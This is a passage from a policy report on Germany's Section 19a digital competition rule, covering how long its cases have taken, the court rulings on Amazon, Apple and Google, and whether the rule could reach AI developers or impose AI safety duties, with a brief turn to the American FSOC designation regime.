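| Completed second-stage cases, average | 2 years 2 months |
| Court review of Amazon's and Apple's designations | 1 year 9 months and 1 year 11 months |
| Older Facebook case, decision by the authority | 2 years 11 months |
| Older Facebook case, from opening to final close | 8 years 7 months |

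Each designation took less than the two years the legislature had allowed. The authority produced decisions of about 250 pages in little more than a year, which is quick for decisions that have to withstand a legal challenge. Three of the five firms did not appeal. The two court reviews were also shorter than the three years or more the legislature had expected under the usual sequence of courts, because these appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice.

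The comparison with Facebook is less convincing. That case, about how the company combined users' data, began in March 2016 and ended in October 2024, when Meta withdrew its appeal. Those eight years and seven months include a long dispute in two German courts and the European Court of Justice over what Facebook could do with its data. The two court reviews under Section 19a dealt only with whether Amazon and Apple belonged in the special class. When the government wrote its report, no court had reviewed a second-stage decision.

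It is fairer to compare the time the authority itself needed. For a firm's first case, designation followed by a second-stage decision takes about three years and five months if each lasts the average time. The Facebook decision took two years and eleven months. The German procedure saves time only if the authority runs the stages in parallel, as it did with Amazon, or uses one designation for several cases, as it has with Alphabet.

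The average of two years and two months also leaves out the slowest cases, because it covers only finished ones, all of which ended with Google's cooperation. The government still counted the Amazon price case as open, although the authority had decided it two months earlier. Measured from its extension to Section 19a in November 2022, that case took almost three years and three months, longer than the authority had needed for its Facebook decision. Adding it would raise the average to nearly two and a half years. Apple's case and Amazon's second case will raise it further whenever they end. The record so far suggests that designation is quick, but that a case against a resisting company takes about as long as it did before Section 19a.

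### The government's verdict and Amazon's

The German government considers Section 19a effective and still necessary alongside the Digital Markets Act, partly because a German designation covers all of a firm's services, including future ones. The government also expects the list of practices to influence designated firms before any case begins, since they can see what the authority might prohibit. It offers no evidence of this effect, which would be hard to observe. It also does not report how many carmakers have bought Google's services separately since 2025, or what happened to prices and rivals in any of the markets concerned.

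While the government was still preparing its report, Amazon's *Innovation, Wettbewerb und Verbrauchernutzen* reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the rule has missed its aims. Its main legal complaint is that the authority can forbid conduct that merely might restrict competition, without proving actual or potential harm, which Amazon believes discourages legitimate competition. Amazon acknowledges that the Federal Court of Justice has hinted that second-stage orders may require some analysis of effects, but says it has not seen this in practice.

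Amazon also complains about the burden of the proceedings. Cases involve repeated requests for information, large amounts of data, algorithms that officials have to understand and elaborate economic models. According to Amazon, its teams have spent weeks and months answering broad requests with no clear goal, and the authority itself has pointed to a shortage of staff. Amazon says that having to justify almost any integration between its services delays new products, but it names no product that the rule has delayed. Finally, it objects that the Federal Court of Justice normally decides questions of law and has little experience establishing complicated economic facts. The government says that allowing only one appeal saves time, but Amazon sees this as a loss of legal protection.

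Amazon's point about workload fits the durations better than the government's account does, though Amazon had an interest because it faced the price case at the time. Its point fits better because the Bundeskartellamt has been slowest where it had to investigate a practice in detail and the company did not give way. In the price case, the authority had to understand a pricing system in a marketplace where a single large seller with 44,000 products can make almost a million price changes in a day.

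The evidence on overlap with European law is mixed. Google's data commitments reached services outside the Digital Markets Act, and Wolters Kluwer notes that its commitments on cars and maps either covered such services or went beyond its European duties for Maps and Play. The Amazon case supports the critics more. The European Commission had already examined Amazon's pricing mechanisms under the general abuse rules, and the Digital Markets Act itself bans clauses that stop sellers from charging less elsewhere. The Bundeskartellamt coordinated its order with the Commission, but the order changes the marketplace only in Germany, so sellers and shoppers in the other 26 member states keep the old system.

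### Expiry and renewal

A designation lasts five years from the date it becomes final, so an unsuccessful appeal prolongs a firm's time under the rule. Amazon, which the authority designated in July 2022, will therefore stay under the rule until about April 2029, almost seven years in all. Apple's designation runs until about March 2030 and Meta's until 2027. Microsoft did not appeal, and its designation runs until the second half of 2029.

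Alphabet's designation will be the first to lapse, in early January 2027, and the provision has no simplified renewal procedure. At the average pace, the authority would have had to begin a new case around October 2025 to avoid a gap, though it could reuse much of its earlier work. It does not appear to have announced a new case by early December 2026.

The authority opened its inquiry into Google's software for cars in November 2026, and Hesse identifies Section 19a as the legal basis. Since an ordinary second-stage case lasts much longer than two months, the authority will presumably need a fresh designation before it can prohibit anything. Section 19a does not state what happens to a pending case when a designation lapses, or whether commitments that a firm made under it continue. The authority will have to answer both questions when the first designation expires.

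### The twelfth amendment

Germany's governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to develop the rules on digital competition further, but Noerr's *12th Amendment to the German Competition Act* (2026) found no substantive change to Section 19a in the economics ministry's draft of June 2026. The draft would end the government's duty to report on the rule, raise the maximum fee for a Section 19a proceeding to €750,000, and require the authority to publish its decisions in full, apart from confidential passages, even while an appeal is pending. It would keep the five-year limit.

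A change to merger control could matter more for AI companies. Germany can already review some takeovers because of their high price, even if the target earns little, but only if the target is substantially active in the country. The draft would also cover targets likely to become active there, generally within two years. Noerr understands this as a response to cases such as Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which the existing rules had not caught. SZA confirms that the government kept the extension in the bill it published in mid-July. The bill was still before parliament on 14 October 2026, when experts at a Bundestag hearing assessed it differently (Jeglinski 2026, *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle*).

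## What have the German courts decided?

Amazon and Apple are the only companies that have appealed against their designations, and both lost. Google challenged a smaller step, the Bundeskartellamt's plan to show confidential parts of its case to competitors, and lost on everything except one quotation. The Federal Court of Justice decided all three cases between February 2024 and March 2025. Amazon's appeal matters most because it was the first against a designation, and because the company challenged almost every part of the decision as well as the court's jurisdiction.

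### A single appeal

In an ordinary competition case, a company appeals first to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, which examines the facts, and then to the Federal Court of Justice, which normally considers only questions of law. Section 19a appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which therefore has to review the facts as well. A company that loses there has no further ordinary appeal. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Digital Markets Regulation Compliance* (2024) calls this a "one-shot matter". The Amazon ruling runs to 117 pages, and Wolters Kluwer's *German Federal Court of Justice Confirms Amazon as Gatekeeper* attributes the unusual length to the court's having to review both facts and law.

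Parliament chose this route for speed. Orders under Section 19a take effect at once, even during an appeal, but a company can ask for their suspension. As the Bundesgerichtshof explains, parliament feared that a dispute over suspension alone could take more than a year if it went through two courts, and that the courts might disagree, as they had over Facebook. The company could then apply again, so nobody would know for years whether the authority could enforce its order. Parliament also wanted to avoid having one court review a company's designation while another reviewed a prohibition against the same company.

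Amazon argued that the short route violated the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, and it wanted the Federal Constitutional Court to decide the question. It saw no need for a quick final ruling because the order already applied. It also argued that the ordinary system would not let conflicting judgments stand, since the Federal Court of Justice has the last word there too. In Amazon's view, the law had only moved fact-finding to a court that does not usually do it.

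The court kept the case, holding that the constitution guarantees access to a court but not to a second one, and that a supreme court may hear a case first for a good reason, such as the need to settle an important matter quickly. It would have objected to parliament's choice only if that choice had been obviously mistaken.

This was a lenient test, and it does not show whether a lower court would have caught errors that the Federal Court of Justice missed. The designation cases are poor evidence on that point because many of the facts were undisputed. Amazon did not contest the authority's account of how its businesses fit together, and the court could rule against Amazon even assuming the company's own surveys were accurate. A dispute about how a complicated technical system works would be a harder test.

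A company can raise recent events in court, because the court judges a designation by the facts at the time of its last hearing. But it has to bring evidence of new developments if it wants the court to investigate them. Amazon pointed to the success of the shopping platforms Temu and Shein and to the expected arrival of TikTok. The court replied that, by Amazon's own account, none of them had yet opened a marketplace in Germany. It added that Amazon knew its own sales and could have used public statistics to show that its market position had weakened, but had not done so.

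### Was Amazon the kind of company the law meant?

Amazon described itself as mainly a retailer that earned less than 30% of its revenue from its marketplace and advertising. The court replied that the law sets no minimum share of revenue. Platform business only has to be more than a wholly minor sideline, and the marketplace alone brought in 22% of Amazon's worldwide revenue in 2021.

Amazon also argued that Section 19a was aimed at digital ecosystems, and that a company runs one only if its products depend on each other and customers find it hard to leave. The court thought this definition too narrow, because an ecosystem can also consist of a platform whose operator competes with the sellers it hosts and sees the data of both its customers and its rivals. Amazon's surveys showed that shoppers and sellers also used many other channels. The court likened this argument to saying that nobody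 depends on a search engine because libraries exist, and did not regard a seller's own website or a shop in town as comparable to an online marketplace.

Finally, Amazon argued that it needs warehouses and staff, whereas "real" digital companies can grow at little extra cost. The court pointed out that Amazon's marketplace can also grow at little extra cost to Amazon, because each new seller bears costs such as logistics.

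### Why an abstract risk is enough

The objection with the widest consequences was that the Bundeskartellamt had not shown any concrete danger to competition. The Bundesgerichtshof held that it did not have to. According to the court's English press release, *Federal Court of Justice confirms Amazon’s paramount significance for competition across markets* (2024), a company's strategic and competitive possibilities are enough, because they create the abstract risk that the provision addresses.

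The court reasoned first that the five factors describe a company's resources and position, which the authority can assess without judging the company's conduct. Second, the first stage of the two-stage procedure identifies companies that could seriously harm competition, so that the authority can act faster once one of them threatens to do so. The authority would gain no time if it had to prove a concrete danger at the first stage. The court remarked that the length and volume of Amazon's own case illustrated the problem.

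Suppose a company runs a marketplace that most sellers need, holds data on millions of shoppers and has enough cash to buy its way into a new business. The authority must show that these advantages would let the company put pressure on sellers or expand into further markets. It need not show that the company plans to do either, or that any rival has lost business.

The court could accept so little proof partly because a designation imposes no duties. Amazon argued that the mere prospect of prohibitions forced it to give up business opportunities and avoid investments, but it named no investment it had dropped. It also had not taken up the Bundeskartellamt's offer to give its view of planned projects in advance. The light burden mattered again when the court considered the constitutional freedom to pursue a business. The court found the restriction justified because network effects make these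 markets prone to concentration, which also limits other companies' freedom to enter them. As evidence of this danger, it cited the research behind the law, including work by Germany's Monopolies Commission and the Stigler Center in the United States.

Anyone who wants to copy the German rule should therefore be careful with this precedent. It supports designating a company on the basis of what it could do. But a law whose duties took effect on the day of designation would burden companies far more, and its defenders could not rely on this part of the court's reasoning.

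Amazon also argued that the authority should have considered exempting parts of the group from the designation. The court answered that the designation has to cover the whole company because nobody can foresee in which market the authority will need to intervene, though second-stage orders cannot reach business in countries outside the EU. Amazon further complained that the designation's five-year term begins only after an unsuccessful appeal, which it said penalised companies for going to court. The court rejected this argument because the authority can issue a new designation after five years anyway.

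### Vagueness

German constitutional law requires a statute to be as precise as its subject allows, so that people can tell whether it applies to them. Amazon wanted the court to interpret "paramount significance for competition across markets" as requiring a concrete danger, to give the phrase firmer limits. The court found the phrase clear enough, given its purpose and the five factors. It compared the phrase with other open terms in the Competition Act, such as the abuse of a dominant position and the relevant market.

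The comparison is fair on wording, but judges had settled the meaning of those older terms over decades. No court had interpreted "paramount significance" when the authority designated Amazon. The two rulings since then have made the phrase more predictable, mainly for companies that resemble Amazon and Apple.

### European law

The Digital Markets Act forbids member states to impose further obligations on gatekeepers for the purpose of keeping markets contestable and fair. But it allows them to apply national competition rules that prohibit other kinds of conduct by a single company, even if these add to gatekeepers' obligations. Amazon, which the European Commission designated as a gatekeeper during the appeal, argued that the ban covered Section 19a because the provision was regulation, comparable to the special rules for companies in a regulated sector.

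The Bundesgerichtshof classified Section 19a as competition law. Sector regulation applies the same rules to everyone in a market, whereas under Section 19a the Bundeskartellamt has to examine each company and then each practice, and the company can defend the practice as justified. Gatekeepers have no such defence under the Digital Markets Act. That law's history also supported the classification, because EU lawmakers had added its exception for national competition rules with Section 19a in mind. Hinck and Podszun (2025) read the ruling as confirming that national competition rules for digital platforms can exist alongside EU regulation.

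The court also rejected the idea that Amazon's new European duties had reduced its significance. A company does not lose a dominant position because the law places special duties on dominant companies, and the same applies to cross-market significance. The court counted the Commission's designation as evidence against Amazon, since the Commission had designated none of its competitors in the German market for marketplace services.

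The German government insists that Section 19a does not go beyond the Digital Markets Act and is simply a different kind of law, but the court described wider powers. For example, the Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from favouring their own offers in rankings, while the German authority can in principle act whenever a company that controls access to a market favours its own offers. These wider powers are legally safe as long as they count as competition law, which explains why the government chooses its words so carefully.

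Amazon's remaining European arguments concerned Germany's failure to notify the Commission of Section 19a(1). Member states have to notify the Commission of draft technical regulations, which can include general rules on online services. The court held that this duty covers only rules for all services or all providers, whereas Section 19a applies to only a few companies. Saugmandsgaard Øe, a former Advocate General of the European Court of Justice, had reached the opposite conclusion in an opinion for Amazon, and some German legal scholars agreed with him. The court thought the answer so obvious that it did not need to ask the European Court of Justice. A court of last instance may decide such a question itself only if no reasonable doubt remains, so this is one of the more vulnerable parts of the ruling.

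### What the Apple ruling added

Apple raised many of the same objections, but the court found nothing new in its arguments about the single appeal. The March 2025 ruling was more useful on what counts as a platform and on companies whose business centres on hardware.

The Bundesgerichtshof held that an operating system is a multi-sided market separate from any app store. A customer may have signed a contract with a mobile network or bought headphones without any involvement from Apple, but iOS still connects them to the phone, which produces the same indirect network effects as an app store. Apple argued that parliament had been thinking only of Windows, which Microsoft sells separately, but the court considered that difference irrelevant. The court also held that running the platform is enough, even if the company does not compete with the other businesses on it the way Amazon does on its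 marketplace.

Apple's hardware argument failed because direct revenue is only one measure of a platform's importance. The court also used more than one measure to compare Apple with its rivals. In the first half of 2021, users downloaded 56.2 billion apps from Google's Play Store and 16.3 billion from Apple's App Store, but they spent $41.5 billion in Apple's store and $23.4 billion in Google's.

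The ruling also clarified the standard of abstract risk. The court still did not adopt the concrete danger requirement that Apple wanted, but it agreed that the authority must examine in each case whether a risk exists and how large it is. The facts behind the five factors can also count in a company's favour. The authority must therefore establish even an abstract risk from the company's actual position.

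### Confidential evidence

The dispute with Google arose from the Bundeskartellamt's case about Google's software for cars. The authority wanted to show part of its findings to TomTom, which makes navigation systems, and Cerence, which makes voice assistants, and ask whether they shared its concerns. It had brought TomTom into the proceedings as an interested party, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Disclosure of Trade and Business Secrets in German Antitrust Investigations*. Google objected that the material contained business secrets.

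On 20 February 2024, the Federal Court of Justice largely sided with the authority. PYMNTS's *German Court Rules Against Google in Competition Case* reports that the authority had to withhold only one direct quotation from Google's internal documents. The other passages either contained no business secrets or were important enough for clarifying the facts to outweigh Google's interest in secrecy.

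According to the official headnotes, reprinted in Fabig's *Entscheidungsbesprechung „Google – Offenlegung“*, the court can hear challenges to procedural steps in Section 19a cases even if those steps are not formal administrative decisions. An authority may also disclose secrets without an express statutory power if other interests outweigh the company's interest in secrecy.

In the Amazon case, the company asked the Bundeskartellamt for the raw answers to the authority's survey of sellers. The authority gave it the questions, the combined results and its own plausibility checks, but kept the individual replies confidential. Even without names, Amazon might have identified sellers by comparing the answers with its own data. The court upheld the refusal, partly because the public has an interest in answers that are not influenced by power relationships. It added that the survey was not decisive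 for the designation.

Both rulings would matter for a safety regime, because a regulator would need evidence from inside the companies, such as test results for unreleased models or records of security failures. It might also want outside experts or competing developers to check that evidence. In Google's case, the court recognised a power to disclose that limits a secrecy rule in Germany's general law on administrative procedure, so its reasoning is not confined to Section 19a. How that reasoning applies to safety is less certain. Showing Google's business secrets to TomTom or Cerence could cost Google money, but the court did not have to weigh secrets that could be dangerous in themselves, such as details of how a model helped to design a weapon. The refusal to release the sellers' answers would be easier to apply to safety, because employees and customers who report problems may also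 fear retaliation.

### What is still open

No court has yet reviewed a second-stage order, but the Federal Court of Justice has scheduled a hearing on Amazon's challenge to the prohibition of its price controls for 26 January 2027, almost a year after the authority's decision (Schebitz 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). The court announced its decision in the designation case on the day of the hearing, but it may take longer this time.

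The main question is how much the Bundeskartellamt has to prove about the effects of a practice, and the Amazon ruling contains strong hints. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, a second-stage order normally requires either a danger to competition or harm that has already occurred. The danger can be that a company will begin or repeat a practice, and the authority may step in even earlier if the digital economy makes this necessary. Even when a practice matches one of the examples in the law, the authority has to consider its possible effects, any efficiencies or other benefits for competition, and whether a ban would be proportionate.

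The case concerned only the designation, so the court could still depart from these remarks. But allowing orders without any look at likely effects would undermine its own argument, because the examination of individual circumstances was one of its main grounds for treating Section 19a as competition law, and therefore as compatible with the Digital Markets Act. The court will probably require some analysis of likely effects, but not proof that harm has already happened. How detailed that analysis must be will largely determine whether the second stage is faster than an ordinary abuse case.

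The court expressly left for later how the Digital Markets Act and the commitments Amazon gave the Commission in 2022 affect particular prohibitions. One of those commitments requires Amazon to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria when it chooses the Featured Offer, and the German price order also concerns the Featured Offer. Orders against a specific online service may also count as restrictions on a provider based in another member state. Germany might then have to involve that state and the Commission beforehand, unless an exception for competition law applies. The court did not have to decide this for Amazon's designation, because a designation does not concern any particular service.

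The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *German Federal Court of Justice Confirms Apple's Designation* (2025) raises a related doubt about the Apple ruling, calling it unsettled whether the Bundeskartellamt can impose similar obligations on a gatekeeper's services that the European designation does not cover. The Amazon ruling suggests that it can, since the court wrote that prohibitions may concern any of a designated company's goods and services, but this too was a remark in a case about designation.

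The January hearing may not settle all of this. Jones Day notes that the price order also rests on the general abuse rules, so the court could in principle uphold the prohibition under those rules, for which it has plenty of precedent, and leave the standard for Section 19a(2) to a later case.

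## Could the existing German rule impose safety duties on AI developers?

The court rulings give the Bundeskartellamt considerable freedom to decide which companies belong to the special class, but this would not help it much with AI safety. Section 19a already covers several frontier developers and could probably cover OpenAI. The authority could not use it to make any of them test models before release, report incidents or protect models from theft, because the statute's list contains no such duty and EU law has already given these matters to the European Commission.

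### Would OpenAI or Anthropic qualify?

Alphabet's designation covers Google DeepMind until it lapses in January 2027, and the rule also reaches the AI products of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic are still outside it. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz's *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), the final report of an expert panel at Germany's economy ministry. But a designation extends only to companies the designated firm controls.

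The first obstacle is that the rule can apply only to companies that run a multi-sided platform, as Franck (2025) points out in *Implementing and Enforcing the EU's Digital Gatekeeper Regulation*. A chatbot that answers questions from its own model looks like an ordinary service with one kind of customer, but it becomes a platform when it directs users to shops, publishers or other companies' apps.

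OpenAI has moved a long way in that direction. In August 2026 the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it had well over 45 million monthly users, according to ntv's *EU überwacht ChatGPT künftig nach "strengsten Vorschriften"* (2026). The classification falls under EU rules on online content and does not bind the Bundeskartellamt, but the authority has already treated general search as a multi-sided market in Google's case. In early December, OpenAI also launched personal assistants called Dots in Germany. They can do research, operate other applications and work on longer tasks, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *KI als Einkaufsberater*.

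The condition is harder to apply to Anthropic, which sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and programmers. Selling to many customers does not make a company a platform. If a law firm uses Claude to review contracts, that does not make Claude more attractive to another group that wants to reach law firms. The authority could point to software makers that connect their products to Claude, or to agents that choose suppliers for their users. It would then have to show that this activity is more than a minor part of Anthropic's business and is significant compared with what rivals offer.

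If OpenAI and Anthropic passed this test, the five factors would give mixed results. Neither company is clearly dominant. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, has acknowledged some rivalry among the basic models behind applications such as ChatGPT, according to osna.fm's *AI Competition Concerns Emerge in Europe*. In a signed opinion in the panel's report, Johannes Reck, head of the travel platform GetYourGuide, predicts that Google will dominate consumer chatbots unless authorities intervene. His company competes with Google's travel products, so he has an interest in intervention. Still, Google can offer its Gemini chatbot to users of its search engine and Android, and OpenAI has no comparable advantage.

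OpenAI and Anthropic have access to a great deal of money, but much of it comes from firms that the authority has already designated. Amazon has announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, which has committed to buying $100 billion of computing capacity from Amazon over the coming years. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and is its main partner for training models. These deals are evidence of financial strength under the German test, since access to capital counts. They also weaken the case that the developers are vertically integrated, because both rent computing power from companies whose models compete with theirs.

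Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz considers Alphabet and Meta to have the data advantage, because only they have access to huge amounts of human-made material through services such as Gmail, YouTube and Instagram. OpenAI has its users' conversations. The Bundeskartellamt expects that the better an assistant knows its user, the less attractive it becomes to switch to a competitor. Anthropic probably gains less from this, since business customers often forbid suppliers to train models on what they submit.

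The strongest argument for designating OpenAI is that other companies depend on it. Retailers may lose direct contact with customers who let an assistant search, compare prices and buy for them, and the assistant's provider then gains influence over what the retailers sell. Developers who build software on Claude depend on Anthropic differently, although they can often switch to another model.

There is therefore a plausible case for designating OpenAI but only a weak one for Anthropic. Because an abstract risk is enough, the Bundeskartellamt would not have to wait until OpenAI had harmed a retailer, but it might still decide that a designation was not worth the effort. Franck can imagine designations beyond the five largest firms, with Booking.com and the ticket seller CTS Eventim as candidates, but thinks the authority weighs the effort of a designation against how much easier it makes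 later cases. That gives it reason to wait when a company has few disputed practices so far.

### Could the authority order a safety duty?

Even if the authority designated OpenAI, at the second stage it could prohibit only the seven types of practice listed in the statute. Franck argues that before prohibiting a practice that matches one of these types, the authority must also explain plausibly how the practice threatens open markets and how an order would help. German administrative law requires authorities to use their discretion for its intended purpose, and the purpose of Section 19a is to protect competition.

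Typical safety duties include testing models before release, reporting incidents and securing model weights. Model weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

No entry on the list comes close to requiring tests before release. A developer that releases an untested model may endanger the public, but it does not by doing so favour its own products, tie them together or shut out a competitor. Rivals that had paid for their own tests might complain that it saved time by skipping them. That would be unfair in the ordinary sense, but the list does not cover it.

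Incident reporting has a partial equivalent in the rule's entry on firms that tell business customers too little about a service. Suppose Microsoft sold companies an AI agent, learned that it had deleted several customers' files and told nobody else. The authority could perhaps order Microsoft to tell its business customers about such faults, since they cannot otherwise judge what they are paying for. But the information would go to customers rather than to a safety regulator, and the order would not cover an incident inside the company with a model it had not yet sold.

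Securing model weights does not fit any entry on the list. Several entries instead allow the authority to open a firm's systems and data to others. Security matters in a Section 19a case mainly as a defence. Apple, for example, is working on its own AI agent while macOS 27.3 makes it harder for other companies' agents to operate programs on a Mac. If the Bundeskartellamt challenged such a restriction, Apple would have to prove that security justified it, and unclear evidence would count against the company. The defence would deserve serious consideration, because an agent with access to the whole computer can do a great deal of damage.

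Supporters of a broader reading could rely on the Facebook case. In 2023 the European Court of Justice allowed competition authorities to consider breaches of data protection law when assessing an abuse of dominance, provided they cooperate with the data protection authorities. By analogy, the Bundeskartellamt might treat a violation of AI safety rules as part of an abuse. But the analogy is limited because the data in the Facebook case was itself a source of market power, whereas skipped safety tests are much more loosely linked to market power. The Bundeskartellamt would also be enforcing another body's safety standard and could not set its own.

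A company also could not take on safety duties by offering binding commitments, because such commitments have to resolve a competition concern, and a promise to test for biological risks would not.

In its second principle, the expert panel asks the government to distinguish strictly between rules that make fair competition possible, including competition law and the Digital Markets Act, and rules that serve other purposes, including the AI Act. The panel recommends enforcing the first group consistently and simplifying the second. Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, welcomed the recommendations as a mandate to act. A government that followed this advice would use Section 19a more often against AI companies and reduce their obligations under safety law.

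### Does EU law leave room?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. According to its first recital, one of the introductory reasons that guide its interpretation, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. The recital mentions AI systems, meaning finished products, but not the general-purpose models inside them. However, the Act also sets harmonised rules for placing those models on the market, so it is hard to argue that member states can still add their own.

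Article 55 covers almost exactly the duties that Section 19a lacks. Providers of the general-purpose models that the Act treats as most risky must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attacks. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce these rules. A German order requiring OpenAI to run a particular test would therefore duplicate or contradict an EU duty, and the authority issuing it would lack jurisdiction.

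Germany has already had to repeal a national law for a similar reason, as Franck shows. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to deal quickly with illegal posts, but the EU later harmonised the subject in its Digital Services Act. Germany could still specify and supplement the EU rules, but only where those rules allowed it.

The AI Act leaves some gaps. It generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it leaves national security to the member states. The German legislature might try to use these gaps, for instance to regulate models that companies use only internally. That would take a new statute, and companies could cite the recital's reference to "development" against it. The Bundeskartellamt could not create such rules through a competition case.

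Germany has also given AI supervision to a different authority. On 11 June 2026, the Bundestag passed a law to implement the AI Act, which makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the central authority for supervising AI systems on the German market. It is also the main German enforcer of the Digital Services Act.

Its powers over frontier developers are limited, however. It can check, for instance, whether recruitment software meets the AI Act's requirements, but the Commission is responsible for the model behind the software. If one company provides both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Act also gives the Commission's AI Office powers over the product. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over models when the authority needs help with its own tasks, and this is the most influence a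 German authority has over how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models.

The Bundeskartellamt can still apply Section 19a alongside the AI Act because competition law and the AI Act have different aims. An order issued for safety reasons would lose that justification. The Federal Court of Justice found Section 19a compatible with the Digital Markets Act because the section is competition law. If the Bundeskartellamt used it to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, Google or Microsoft could argue that the order fell outside competition law.

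### What the rule could reach

The authority has much more scope to act when an AI product raises a competition problem, and it needs no new law to do so against the five designated firms. According to the academic commentary accompanying the panel's recommendations, the Bundeskartellamt has not yet used Section 19a specifically to promote competition in AI, but possible cases include bundling and the withholding of essential inputs.

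Microsoft's integration of Copilot into Office is an obvious candidate for a bundling case, especially as the company's European gatekeeper duties did not cover Office when the Bundeskartellamt designated the company. The authority would have to show that the combination impedes competitors in a market where Microsoft is not yet dominant but can expand rapidly. Microsoft could reply that customers benefit from an assistant that can read their documents and calendar.

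A case about withheld inputs could arise in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70% of the European cloud market, and they also sell or develop AI models. If one of them gave its own models better access to scarce chips than it gave an independent developer, the authority could examine whether this obstructed a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more likely to benefit from such a case than to be its target.

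User data would be the most familiar area for the authority to act on, after the case that led to Google's 2023 commitments. Meta uses content from Facebook and Instagram by default to train its AI. If the authority showed that pooling data from several services for training raised barriers for competitors, it could use the entry on data processing to require designated firms to give users a real choice first.

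European cases already cover some of the most prominent disputes. The European Commission has opened a case against Meta under the general abuse rules over the exclusive integration of its AI into WhatsApp. Under the Digital Markets Act, it is examining whether Google gives its own AI service better access than other providers to Android functions such as voice activation and the ability to read the screen. Franck sees the German rule as a quicker way to respond to generative AI and to test possible extensions of the European law. But the Bundeskartellamt may impose on gatekeepers only obligations that go beyond the European ones, so it must first work out how far the European duties go, which is often unclear for new products.

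The authority has been discussing AI for years. Mundt called it "an accelerant of the first order" for competition problems when he presented the 2023/24 annual report, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *AI as an accelerant for market concentration*. He expected AI to turn the large companies' platforms into closed ecosystems. In June 2025 the authority held an expert meeting on the danger that a few digital corporations would control key stages of AI production, according to Noerr's *Private enforcement against digital companies in Germany on the rise* (2026).

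The authority's most detailed statement is a working paper on AI agents, published on 8 December 2026. According to Nicolas, the authority is concerned that a marketplace's shopping assistant could favour the marketplace's own products, and that companies with their own operating systems and app stores could make it harder for rival assistants to use important functions. It also expects bias to be hard to prove, because an AI system can give different answers to the same request. A single biased recommendation therefore proves little, and investigators may struggle to show a systematic preference. The government's hopes for applying Section 19a to AI also concern market power.

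The Bundeskartellamt can also act without designating a company. After a sector inquiry, it can order far-reaching remedies if it finds a significant distortion of competition, even against companies that have done nothing wrong. Parliament streamlined the procedure in 2026 in response to high fuel prices, and SZA expects the change to attract attention in other industries (*Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 1. Halbjahr 2026*, 2026). An inquiry into AI models could reach Anthropic without any finding that it runs a platform. The remedies would still have to address competition, so this power has the same limit as the designation rule.

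### Does protecting competition make AI safer?

Competition cases could affect safety even if the authority did not intend them to. If most hospitals, banks and software companies relied on one model, a hidden flaw in it would affect all of them at once. Rules that make it easier to change providers would reduce this danger and let customers leave a developer whose products proved unsafe. The panel recommends that public bodies reduce their dependence on dominant providers of software, models and cloud services. It also favours open-source software, partly because outsiders can inspect the code. The panel concedes that openness does not guarantee security, citing the backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz-utils, a widely used open-source program with too few maintainers.

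Competition can also weaken safety. A developer that fears losing its lead has a reason to shorten its tests, and a successful competition policy produces more companies close to the lead. In a statement printed in the panel's report, the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton advises governments to help the companies in second and third place catch up. That is sensible advice for keeping prices low and products varied, but with models that could help with cyberattacks, it also means more developers for a safety regulator to supervise and less time for each to be careful.

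Which effect is stronger probably depends on the practice. Letting a company move its data from one assistant to another reduces dependence and does little to speed up the development of more capable models. Requiring a leading firm to share data that rivals can use to train their models would do more to intensify the race. The panel's commentary proposes a similar measure for the Digital Markets Act, by extending Google's duty to share search data to feedback data from AI models. The completed Section 19a cases cannot show which effect is stronger, since they concerned news, maps and user data rather than frontier models.

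Competition law can also discourage developers from slowing down together. If several agreed to delay a release until every company had passed the same safety test, they would be limiting competition among themselves and might break cartel rules. However, German law lets companies planning an important cooperation with competitors ask the Bundeskartellamt to decide whether it sees grounds to intervene. The draft amendment to the Competition Act would extend this option to agreements between suppliers and customers, as SZA reports. A favourable decision would not bind the European Commission, but it would help a joint safety effort more than any order the Bundeskartellamt could issue under Section 19a.

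## What happened when other regulators designated firms?

Competition law cannot impose safety duties, so a legislature that wanted to designate AI developers for such duties would need a new statute. It could learn from designation regimes in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. The American regime for large financial companies is the closest precedent, because Congress created it to keep one company's troubles from damaging the whole economy. It has also been the least successful. Regulators designated four companies, lost the only court case that reached a judgment, and had removed the last designation by the end of 2018.

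### The American financial council

In September 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed more mortgage investments than it could cover. AIG was not a bank, and the Federal Reserve did not supervise it. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of senior financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Section 113 of the Act lets the council place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. According to FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree.

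The statute combines a numerical threshold with open-ended criteria. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a company only if financial activities account for at least 85% of its revenue or assets. The council must also find that serious financial distress at the company, or the size, mix or interconnectedness of its business, could threaten US financial stability. Rosemary Collyer's ruling in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) lists ten factors that the council must consider when it assesses the effects of distress, including how much the company borrows, how far it depends on short-term funding, how important it is as a lender, and how closely other regulators already watch it. The council may add any other risk-related factor it finds appropriate.

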